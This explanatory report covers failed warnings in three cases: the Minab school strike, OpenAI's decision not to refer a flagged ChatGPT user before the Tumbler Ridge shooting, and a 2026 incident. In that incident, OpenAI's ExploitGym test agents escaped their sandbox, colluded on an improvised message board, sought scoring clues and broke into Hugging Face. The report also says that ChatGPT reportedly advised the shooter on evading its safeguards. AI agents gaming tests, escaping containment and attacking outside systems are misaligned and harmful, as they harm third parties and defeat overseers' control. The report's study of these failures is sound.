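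Almost everything known about the American side of the strike comes from anonymous sources, because the Pentagon had not published its investigation by the autumn of 2026. The most detailed account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. It draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry and more than two dozen other people. CNN's main report, on 7 July, relied on three people familiar with the decisions. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, published by CNN the following week, restated that report's findings and added new ones.

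### Ten years of visible changes

The school once shared a compound with the base. CNN described satellite images from 2013, 2016 and December 2025, as relayed by Al Jazeera's *سي إن إن* and by 袁 (2026) in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a report for China's state news agency Xinhua. Bloomberg and Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cover the years between.

| Date | What the images show |
|---|---|
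| 2013 | The school and the base share one compound. |
| 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance. |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible, and work on the school's walls and entrances appears complete. |
| 2018 | The walls are brightly painted, and the ground has a football pitch and play markings. |
| 2022–2024 | A wall goes up between the base and a nearby clinic. |
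| December 2025 | Dozens of people are in the school yard. |

Just Security adds that the watchtowers had gone by 2016 and that the school had been online for years.

People disagree about how easy these changes were to notice. Newser summarises a report by the news site Semafor in which former military officials and others call them subtle, and say that analysts missed them or never entered the school in US databases. According to Ynet's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*, the Associated Press found features visible from the air that could have identified the school as civilian. Hindsight is a problem here, as it was in judging the Kabul video, because anyone who studies the images now knows what to look for. But an American analyst reportedly noticed the changes without hindsight in 2019, seven years before the strike.

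The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the military's database of potential targets and gives each site an identification number. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report from March, cites two sources who said that Central Command, which ran the attack, created the strike coordinates from the agency's outdated information. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story, cites several people who said the school building was on the list. So the missiles seem to have hit what the planners aimed at, and a more accurate weapon would have made no difference.

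### The analyst's note

In June, Bloomberg reported that one analyst had detected changes to the site as early as 2019 and had logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which targeting staff rely on. A source gave CNN a similar account. According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes, but the finding never reached the main database and nobody passed it up to decision-makers.

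Later accounts describe the note in stronger terms. Bloomberg mentions only "remarks about the modifications". Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* says that the site appeared to have changed and now included a school behind a fence, though it is unclear whether the analyst used the word "school". Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon in a July letter why the school stayed on the target list after American intelligence had "warned that it should be removed" (Office of Senator Kaine (2026)). Kaine may have information that reporters don't. The wording matters because a note that only mentioned a new wall would have left its readers to work out what the wall meant, without asking them to decide whether to remove the target.

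Kaine also wrote that the analyst's concerns were "ignored". If the press accounts are right, that is probably the wrong word, because nobody with the power to correct the target record appears to have read the concerns. In the same letter, he asked what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about a target and for someone to then review it. If none existed in 2019, writing the remark in whatever tool was open may have been all the analyst could do.

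Connecting the two systems would have helped, but somebody would still have had to match the remark to the right target record, judge whether it was correct and change the classification. One remedy would be to keep a site off strike lists while a remark about its use remains unanswered. But analysts presumably write many remarks, most of which have no bearing on whether a site is military, and a strict rule could block hundreds of genuine targets at the start of a war. That would be a serious drawback if the remarks were only a week old, but in this case there had been about seven years to answer the remark.

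### The warnings in the databases

The analyst's note was about one compound, while the database warnings in CNN's report were about the age of the intelligence and seem to have covered many Iranian targets. Straight Arrow News names the two databases as the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the Pentagon's older system, and the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), the AI-powered system due to replace it. According to 袁, both carried clear warnings that users had to update information on Iranian targets before relying on it. Al Jazeera adds that a senior officer had to approve such a site before it could go on the strike list.

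These warnings got further than the analyst's note. Common Dreams reports that CNN's three sources said senior military officials received them. Two of the sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency", to supply targets quickly at the start of the war, and that this decision directly contributed to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

A warning that a record is old doesn't show what has changed at the site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 targets had such a warning and that three of the 600 had become civilian sites. A commander who overrode every warning would be right 597 times, but would also approve strikes on three civilian sites. Comparing each record with a recent satellite image might take ten minutes, or 100 hours for all 600, so ten analysts could finish in ten hours. They would not catch everything, and a full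 review of each target would take far longer, but a quick look can reveal something like a painted playground.

Analysts updated some records before the war. They began with what CNN's sources called higher-level targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, because these could move and posed the most direct threat to American forces. That order made sense, since a ten-year-old location for a mobile launcher is useless. Fixed sites came last, and many had not been updated when the war began.

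Commanders could have delayed strikes on the fixed sites until analysts had checked them. But according to Bloomberg, the Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list, and the Minab site became a recommended target for the first day. The site was therefore among the first to be attacked even though it was near the back of the queue for checking. The commanders' best defence is that they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond, and a base left alone for a week might have dispersed its boats and crews. That is a good reason to strike the base early, but a weaker one for including a building at the edge of the compound whose record nobody had updated.

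It is also unclear what "bypassed" means. An officer may have dismissed a warning on each record, which would mean that an officer at least had the Minab record open when approving it. Or someone may have waived the requirement for the whole list, and then it is possible that nobody in authority looked at that record.

### What Maven did with the record

Once the site was in the target records, staff fed it into the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to apply computer vision and machine learning to military data. It now combines more than 150 data inputs, according to Bloomberg. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems for combat decisions. In Maven they can identify a target, choose the forces to attack it and start the attack from one screen.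 The AI Incident Database, a public register of reported harms involving AI, says that Maven reportedly included Anthropic's Claude model. The register describes the targeting campaign as a whole and does not show that a language model chose the school.

The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven is used after the first intelligence inputs and before the later reviews. Better software for matching targets to weapons or to the operation's aims will not correct a classification that was already wrong when it went in.

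Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

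Palantir's answer may settle who was contractually responsible, but it does not explain how the misunderstanding lasted until the war. Palantir employs former senior military officials, some of whom work inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running. They may never have heard that staff were counting on a check that did not exist. A short list of what Maven did not check would have taken little effort to write.

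Semafor's sources blame human error rather than a rogue algorithm. Bloomberg's account is compatible with that, because trusting software to do a job it doesn't do is also human error.

### Whether CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts fit together

At first sight, the accounts conflict. CNN's sources say senior commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence. Officials cited by Bloomberg say some staff were waiting for Maven to produce such warnings, which suggests they had not seen any.

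Both could be true if the warnings appeared in MIDB and MARS but did not carry over into Maven. Senior officers would then have known that much of the intelligence was old, while staff working in Maven would have seen a classification with no sign of its age and taken the lack of a flag to mean the record was sound. Each group could have assumed that the other had dealt with the problem.

Aydogan makes this harder to believe by describing the alerts as built into the Pentagon's "target-development platform". If that platform was Maven, staff were waiting for alerts that were already on their screens. Even then, they may have expected something more specific. A general notice that Iranian data need updating is much less useful than an alert that a supposed barracks has a playground. The first explanation seems more likely, since both Straight Arrow News and 袁 say the warnings appeared in the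 older databases.

The accounts also assign blame differently. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg describe an accumulation of small decisions rather than a single catastrophic one, while two of CNN's sources point to a choice by senior commanders. People who have worked on an inquiry may prefer an explanation in which nobody made a terrible decision, and people angry with their commanders may prefer one in which somebody did. But CNN's sources said only that the choice contributed to the strike, so the other failures could have contributed too. If the systems logged who saw and dismissed each warning, investigators should be able to settle the matter.

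### The checks added afterwards

After the strike, Palantir built new functions into Maven. According to a person familiar with the work, they "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target" and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

Some staff thought they already had this check, and it could well have caught the mismatch between the label and the images. But the evidence that it works comes from one unnamed person, who gave no figures for how many errors it finds or misses, or how often it raises a false alarm. It is also unclear whether it can search systems like the one that held the 2019 note. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders had overridden warnings before, so the check's usefulness depends heavily on whether they can dismiss the new ones as easily.

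### A thousand targets in a day

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets. CNN's sources said Pentagon leaders kept pressing officers for more targets in the last stage before the war and for weeks after it began.

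Maven made this pace possible. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. In the lead-up to the Iran war, much of that work took several minutes. The military could in principle have used the time saved to check old records, but the officials' account suggests that it used the speed to strike more targets sooner.

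After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon built up civilian harm mitigation teams, whose job was to look for civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of them before the Minab strike. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut a number of teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Central Command's team from ten to one. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that the original workforce was around 200, including about 30 at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and that Central Command later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. ProPublica also reports that Central Command had 16 such staff in early 2025, rather than ten, perhaps because it counts people outside the core team.

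No one on the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials blamed both the staff cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. The rules did not require a review, though one had become routine in recent years. Restoring the posts would not have been enough, because someone also had to send the team the target list.

Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. It might have, because the school had its own entrance, a painted yard and a presence online, which a team looking for civilians could have found. ProPublica describes how Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist and senior adviser in the programme, kept thinking about what might have been different as news of the deaths came in. But even ten people reviewing everything struck on the first day would have had 100 targets each. They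 would probably have started with targets in crowded cities, and might have reached a site recorded as a naval base in a small town late in their list. A team that had spent the previous year mapping schools around Iranian bases would have had a much better chance than one that received the list a few days before the war.

### The dead, and who accepts responsibility

Iranian state media count 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead, a total of 182 people. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, identified victims by name and recorded at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including 120 children, while Bloomberg reports at least 123 children killed. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators cite reports that about 120 children and at least 175 people in total were killed. They write that, if true,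 this would be the largest civilian casualty incident caused by the US military since 1991.

The Iranian total is 26 higher than Amnesty's, but it contains 48 more children and 22 fewer adults, so missing names cannot explain the whole difference. The Iranian Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب* reproduces a breakdown by the Republican congressman Thomas Massie that also adds up to 156: at least 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents who were trying to get their children out, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a teacher's unborn child. State media may have counted some adults as children. The counts based on names are better evidence, though Airwars presents its own as a minimum.

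President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that the military's own preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. By June the government had still not officially admitted responsibility, saying only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. In July, Trump told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but he also claimed, without offering evidence, that images of the missile fragments could be "AI generated".

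A UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The finding is not binding, but courts could use it later. The Pentagon declined to comment. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

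CNN's report is relevant to the mission's phrase about negligence. A commander who never learned that a record was old may have made an honest or a careless mistake, but one who saw the warning and approved the strike anyway knowingly put whoever was in the building at risk. Seeing the warning is still not the same as knowing the building was a school, and none of the accounts suggests that anyone who approved the strike knew that.

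### An unpublished investigation

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Bloomberg. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. An official told NPR that it would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). The general who led the investigation came from outside Central Command and reportedly submitted his findings to Central Command in April.

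Cohen reports that leaders never ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. His sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. They also said that leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official said instead that the formal investigation replaced the third stage and had to be independent of any agency with a role in the strike. The official has a point, because the DIA had supplied the outdated record. But one of Cohen's sources replied that both reviews could have run at the same time, and an investigator could have weighed the DIA's analysis with its role in mind.

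The secrecy may also have kept a warning from people who needed it. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, even though commanders still striking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. An officer approving another old record in April would have had good reason to ask how the Minab record was approved.

The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that by mid-October, advisers to Hegseth had told some Pentagon staff they planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Officials had made no final decision on timing, and the Pentagon said its investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the department to hand over the report. Later in the autumn, when Massie introduced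 articles of impeachment against Hegseth that cited Minab, the Pentagon still said it was investigating, according to Mehr News Agency.

### Belgrade, 1999

Outdated databases had led American aircraft to hit a civilian building before. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, publicly explained the error to the House intelligence committee about 11 weeks later. The CIA had proposed bombing the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Its officers had the right street address but used an unsound method to find it on a map and picked the wrong building. Reviewers missed the error because their databases still showed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996.

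Tenet also described an intelligence officer who suspected that the building was not the arms agency's headquarters, though he did not know it was an embassy. He raised his doubts with colleagues before the attack, but it went ahead.

The planners in 1999 misplaced the building they wanted to hit, while those in 2026 apparently hit the building they had chosen but were wrong about what it was. The Belgrade officer also told people working on the target about his doubts, which the Minab analyst apparently did not do or had no way to do. The officer's experience suggests that connecting the analyst's system to the target database might not have saved the school unless somebody also had to resolve the doubt before the strike could go ahead.

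## Tumbler Ridge, 2025–2026: a flagged ChatGPT account and the decision not to call the police

The analyst's note about the Minab compound apparently never reached anyone who could correct the target record. In June 2025, a warning about a ChatGPT user did reach employees at OpenAI, which runs the chatbot. After software flagged the account, they reviewed it and considered calling the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not call the police.

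On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, shot dead her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, Canada. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils and an educational assistant before killing herself.

### From the flag to the call

OpenAI explained its decision mainly in a letter from O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, to Canada's artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, sent 16 days after the attack. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, has confirmed when OpenAI contacted it.

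| Date | Event | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | An automated monitor detects the account. | OpenAI |
| June 2025 | Staff review the account and consider telling the police. | OpenAI |
| June 2025 | About a dozen employees debate whether to do so. | Press reports based on unnamed sources |
| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the account without telling the police. | OpenAI |
| Before the attack | Van Rootselaar uses a second account. | OpenAI, which found it after her name became public |
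| 10 February 2026 | Van Rootselaar kills eight people. | RCMP |
| After the attack | OpenAI contacts the RCMP. | OpenAI and the RCMP |

An RCMP spokesman confirmed the last step by email on 21 February, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026), a press report on a Maryland state website.

OpenAI confirmed to reporters that its staff considered a referral to the police (CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026)). The details of the debate are less certain. They come from a Wall Street Journal report, which ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026) summarises. Cia Edmonds, whose daughter survived being shot in the head and neck, has claimed that 12 employees "advocated to contact Canadian authorities" (CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families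 suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026)). But the press reports describe about a dozen people debating the question, and some may have argued against contacting the police.

O'Leary did not say who made the decision. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that the safety team recommended telling the police and that company leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, overruled it. If the allegation is true, the warning reached the top of the company; if not, a manager much lower down may have made the decision by applying a written rule.

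### What the reviewers could see

The monitor scanned for misuse of ChatGPT, including the possible furthering of violent activities, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Press reports say that over several days Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence. The monitor may have flagged her conversations more than once. Two McGill University researchers, Owen and Hayes (2026), write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to Canadian ministers, that it did so several times that month, whereas O'Leary mentions only that it detected the account.

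Staff then decided that the account broke OpenAI's usage policy, which led to the ban, but that it did not warrant a referral to the police. O'Leary stressed that they relied on "what we could see at that time".

Some of the most alarming conversations reported in the press may have taken place after the June 2025 review. The magazine Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its own safeguards. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine did not describe its sources. A second Mother Jones article covered conversations about guns in the months before the attack, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). If those conversations took place on the second account, the June 2025 reviewers could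 not have read them.

The reviewers may have had other reasons for concern. In December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, said a central issue in the lawsuits was how ChatGPT responded to a user who identified herself as a minor and described mental health problems (Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026)). Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI banned her. If she mentioned her age and state of mind on the first account, the reviewers had information that would matter a great deal to a doctor or social worker, even though it did not amount to a plan.

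### How the test treats violence without a plan

OpenAI has worded its threshold in two ways. O'Leary wrote that staff had found no "credible and imminent planning". The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes the company's threshold as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others".

If the rule said "or", a credible plan with no date would have been enough for a referral, so the reviewers must have thought the account showed neither a credible plan nor an imminent one. If it said "and", they might have believed she was dangerous but not referred her because nothing suggested she would act soon. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these statements whether the reviewers took her seriously.

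Three invented users show where the wording matters. A novelist spends a week drafting a chapter about a school shooting. A man names a school, mentions his rifle and says he will go there on Friday. A 17-year-old girl describes shootings for several days but never mentions a place, a weapon of her own or a date. The first two cases are easy to decide under either wording. In the third, a reviewer who looks for a target, a means and a time will find none of them and has to decide against calling the police, however disturbing the messages are, so the girl loses her account and nobody contacts her.

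The old criteria seem to have worked roughly like this, since O'Leary described the later change as allowing for users who don't discuss the "target, means, and timing" of an attack.

The reviewers may have applied their rule correctly, since the attack was still seven or eight months away. American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiring with Van Rootselaar, and allege that the two prepared the attack in messages that began in November 2025. She has pleaded not guilty, and her trial is due in December 2027 (Charlebois, 2026, *Roommates agree to supervise alleged B.C. mass shooting co-conspirator if released*). If Van Rootselaar had no plan in June, the reviewers could not have found one in her conversations, however well they read them. Whether harm is imminent is a sensible test for sending police immediately, but a poor one for deciding whether someone should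 check on a teenager over the coming months.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. The company had also made its criteria more flexible, so that staff could refer a user who might soon become violent but had not described a full plan. She added that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account "if it were discovered today".

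That is a large concession, though OpenAI made it knowing about the attack. It is also hard to reconcile with the word "imminent", which the company kept. Either OpenAI now interprets the word loosely, or the conversations contained something more urgent than it has described.

OpenAI had probably started to loosen its criteria before the attack, since O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago". The banned account was already in its records, but she did not mention any effort to re-examine accounts that staff had judged by the old rule. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March, Solomon asked Altman to have the company review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP.

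OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to point distressed users to local helplines. Direct contacts would make referrals faster, but the problem in June 2025 was that the company chose not to call the police, even though staff had months to do so.

Better detection of banned users who return could matter more. OpenAI already had a system for this, but it missed Van Rootselaar's second account. A ban that a user can evade may make things worse, because a reviewer who reads the new account won't know about the old one. O'Leary promised to strengthen the system and periodically reassess the thresholds at which the automated monitors react to possible violence.

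### What Canadian authorities wanted

Solomon met OpenAI's leaders two days before O'Leary wrote her letter. He said afterwards that Canadians expected AI companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", and that OpenAI had offered no substantial new safety measures (Bloomberg, *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting*, 2026). Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened to legislate unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. In April, Solomon said Canada's AI Safety Institute was assessing the company's safety protocols.

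Owen and Hayes urged ministers to cover chatbots in a revised Online Harms Act, a proposed law on dangerous online content. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wanted changes to the Criminal Code so that prosecutors could hold AI companies responsible for crimes arising from their technology. She was still pressing for these changes in November, when she left office after her party lost an election.

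The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating. The office asked OpenAI for its policies and details of ChatGPT's interactions with Van Rootselaar, and in September it ordered the company to produce them. OpenAI has challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

In July, Sharma said a coroner's inquest was forthcoming. The RCMP's criminal investigation was still open, and the force had not ruled out charges (Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI*).

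### The lawsuits

Families of the victims began suing OpenAI and Altman in California in April 2026. Their lawyers chose California because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000 and often gives nothing to the relatives of a child who was wrongfully killed. Pupils and staff at the school filed 30 more suits in September, bringing the total to 37. These plaintiffs are asking for all of OpenAI's internal documents on the decision not to inform the police (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The documents could show who made the decision and which version of the threshold they used.

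British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI later the same month. They accuse the company of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and selling a defective product, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police, saying he was "deeply sorry". British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient" (DW). OpenAI has, however, asked a U.S. court to dismiss the families' lawsuits. It argues that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

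OpenAI also wanted to keep the conversations sealed, partly to protect the Canadian police investigation. Corley refused on 3 December and ordered the parties to file the complaints publicly by 8 December, with only one name and any practical instructions for making weapons blacked out. Publication should help outsiders judge how alarming the conversations were, though the plaintiffs chose which passages to include.

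### The case for a lower bar, and the case against

Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, an American group, wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies in December 2026. The 21 prosecutors who signed the letters called on the companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams (WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*).

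OpenAI had Van Rootselaar's violent conversations, while the police knew about her history. They had visited her home several times over her mental health, most recently in the spring of 2025, and had at some point taken guns from the home and later returned them. OpenAI's reviewers could hardly have known any of this, but a local officer who received the conversations could have compared them with the police file. The case is a good argument against requiring the company to judge credibility first, because that rule leaves the judgment to people who know less about the user.

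O'Leary argued for caution, writing that OpenAI has to protect the privacy of the vast majority of its users, the hundreds of millions who use the chatbot responsibly. Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, so under a looser rule, most of the people OpenAI referred to the police would never have hurt anyone. Police would then have their private conversations and might visit their homes, which can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

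A looser rule could also discourage people from seeking help. A frightened teenager who thinks a chatbot might report her may stop confiding in anyone, even a doctor, and then neither the company nor the police will get a warning.

How much weight these drawbacks deserve depends partly on how many referrals the police would receive. Suppose ten million Canadians use ChatGPT, and each year one in 100,000 writes something as worrying as Van Rootselaar did in June 2025. The police would receive 100 referrals a year, which they could probably check with some care. If the rate were one in 1,000, they would receive 10,000, and officers would soon start to skim them. Both rates are invented, but OpenAI could estimate the real one from its own records.

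Sending some cases to a crisis team instead of the police would reduce the harm of a mistaken referral. The team would still read someone's private messages, and it could not take away a gun. But for a minor who describes shootings for days, a referral to a crisis team still seems better than a ban with no further contact.

### What a referral might have changed

British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that one phone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, since officers would have had more than seven months to visit, ask about guns in the house and speak to her doctors. But earlier police visits and hospital treatment had not resolved her problems, and another visit might have achieved no more.

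Whether police had once seized a gun used in the attack is in dispute. In February, the RCMP said it had never seized the shotgun it believed Van Rootselaar used at home or the main weapon it believed she used at the school. In November, lawyers for the alleged co-conspirator claimed in a court filing that the RCMP had taken and then returned a gun she used in the attack, as Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* reports. No court has tested the claim, and the RCMP has declined to add to its account because of a publication ban. One relative said the seized guns were returned only about a month before the attack, long after OpenAI's review. If the lawyers are right, a referral on file might have persuaded the police to keep the gun, but if the RCMP is right, a referral would have had to help in some other way.

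The same lawyers say that Van Rootselaar had also shared violent fantasies with other people, none of whom told the police. This does not excuse OpenAI's decision not to call the police, but it makes it harder to attribute the outcome to that decision alone.

The case by itself also can't show how unusual the account looked in June 2025. It may have stood out from everything else the reviewers read that month or resembled hundreds of accounts whose owners never hurt anyone. O'Leary promised transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police but gave no figures in her letter. The review that Solomon requested could supply some, such as how many accounts flagged in the past year the company would now refer to the police. Police could then check how many of those users had gone on to harm someone.

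## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: the alerts that came before the agents' attack

A year after OpenAI's staff had to judge a warning about a customer in the Tumbler Ridge case, they had to judge warnings about the company's own AI agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Staff had noticed signs of trouble in May and had investigated two alerts in the two weeks before the break-in.

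Most of the evidence about these warnings comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) relies on the same report, so it doesn't confirm the account independently. Times below are in UTC.

### The test and the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

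Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left notes for one another on Artifactory, an internal server that was only supposed to supply them with software packages, and reached the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get into its servers and copy private data and code.

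In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored.

### What staff did with each signal

| Date | Signal | Who received it | What they did |
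|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Use of the message board and disallowed internet access | An internal team | OpenAI has not said |
| 27 June | Alert about scanning of the research network | On-call responders | Traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Alert after Artifactory crashed | Incident responders | Took the server offline and rebuilt it; testing resumed on 7 July |
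| 16 July | Hugging Face's public announcement of a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked the next day whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual account activity | Incident responders | Stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

On 26 May, agents in training used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed the disallowed access. OpenAI says in its online account of the incident that the "broader containment and alignment implications" were not yet understood. It does not name the team or say whom the team told.

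Other agents went further that day, using exposed login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository on the site and set up a small relay program there. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity led to the July attack, and it does not say that anyone noticed the activity at the time.

The May observation also mattered because training rewards a model for completing tasks, so an agent that succeeds by using a forbidden tool may learn to do it again. The message board and the route to the internet were open while OpenAI trained the research model that led the attack. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply as training went on. If the team's observation had reached the people running the training, they would have had about six weeks to correct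 the behaviour before the attack.

On the evening of 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff to scanning of the research network, and responders traced it to the test. According to OpenAI, they linked it to agents using the Artifactory server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not have to stop.

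That advice is easier to understand in a hacking test, where agents are supposed to probe computers. Most alerts about probing will correctly report harmless activity, so a responder has to work out whether the agents have gone beyond their task. These agents had, and the responders seem to have known it. The responders may have thought this was acceptable because all the activity they could see was inside OpenAI's own research network. The agents kept control of the server for eight more days.

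Heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. An alert on 5 July led responders to an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken over the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. About five and a half hours after they opened the incident, a rebuilt server was running without the flaw that the agents had used to gain control. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

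Testing resumed on 7 July. The first agents in Wijk and colleagues' data started at about 21:00, and just after midnight agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server. By the following evening they had a new message board. OpenAI lists no further alert to its staff until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. Its own AI had helped detect and investigate the attack, according to Scientific American, but the company did not know which language model was behind it. It described the attacker as an autonomous agent framework that seemed to be built on tools for security research.

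OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Twelve days earlier, it had repaired a server that its own hacking agents had taken over, so it had some reason to ask whether the intruders were also its agents. On 20 July, Hugging Face told OpenAI that its evidence included the name of OpenAI's server. If investigators had already found the name by 17 July, asking that day could have established whether the intruders were OpenAI's agents.

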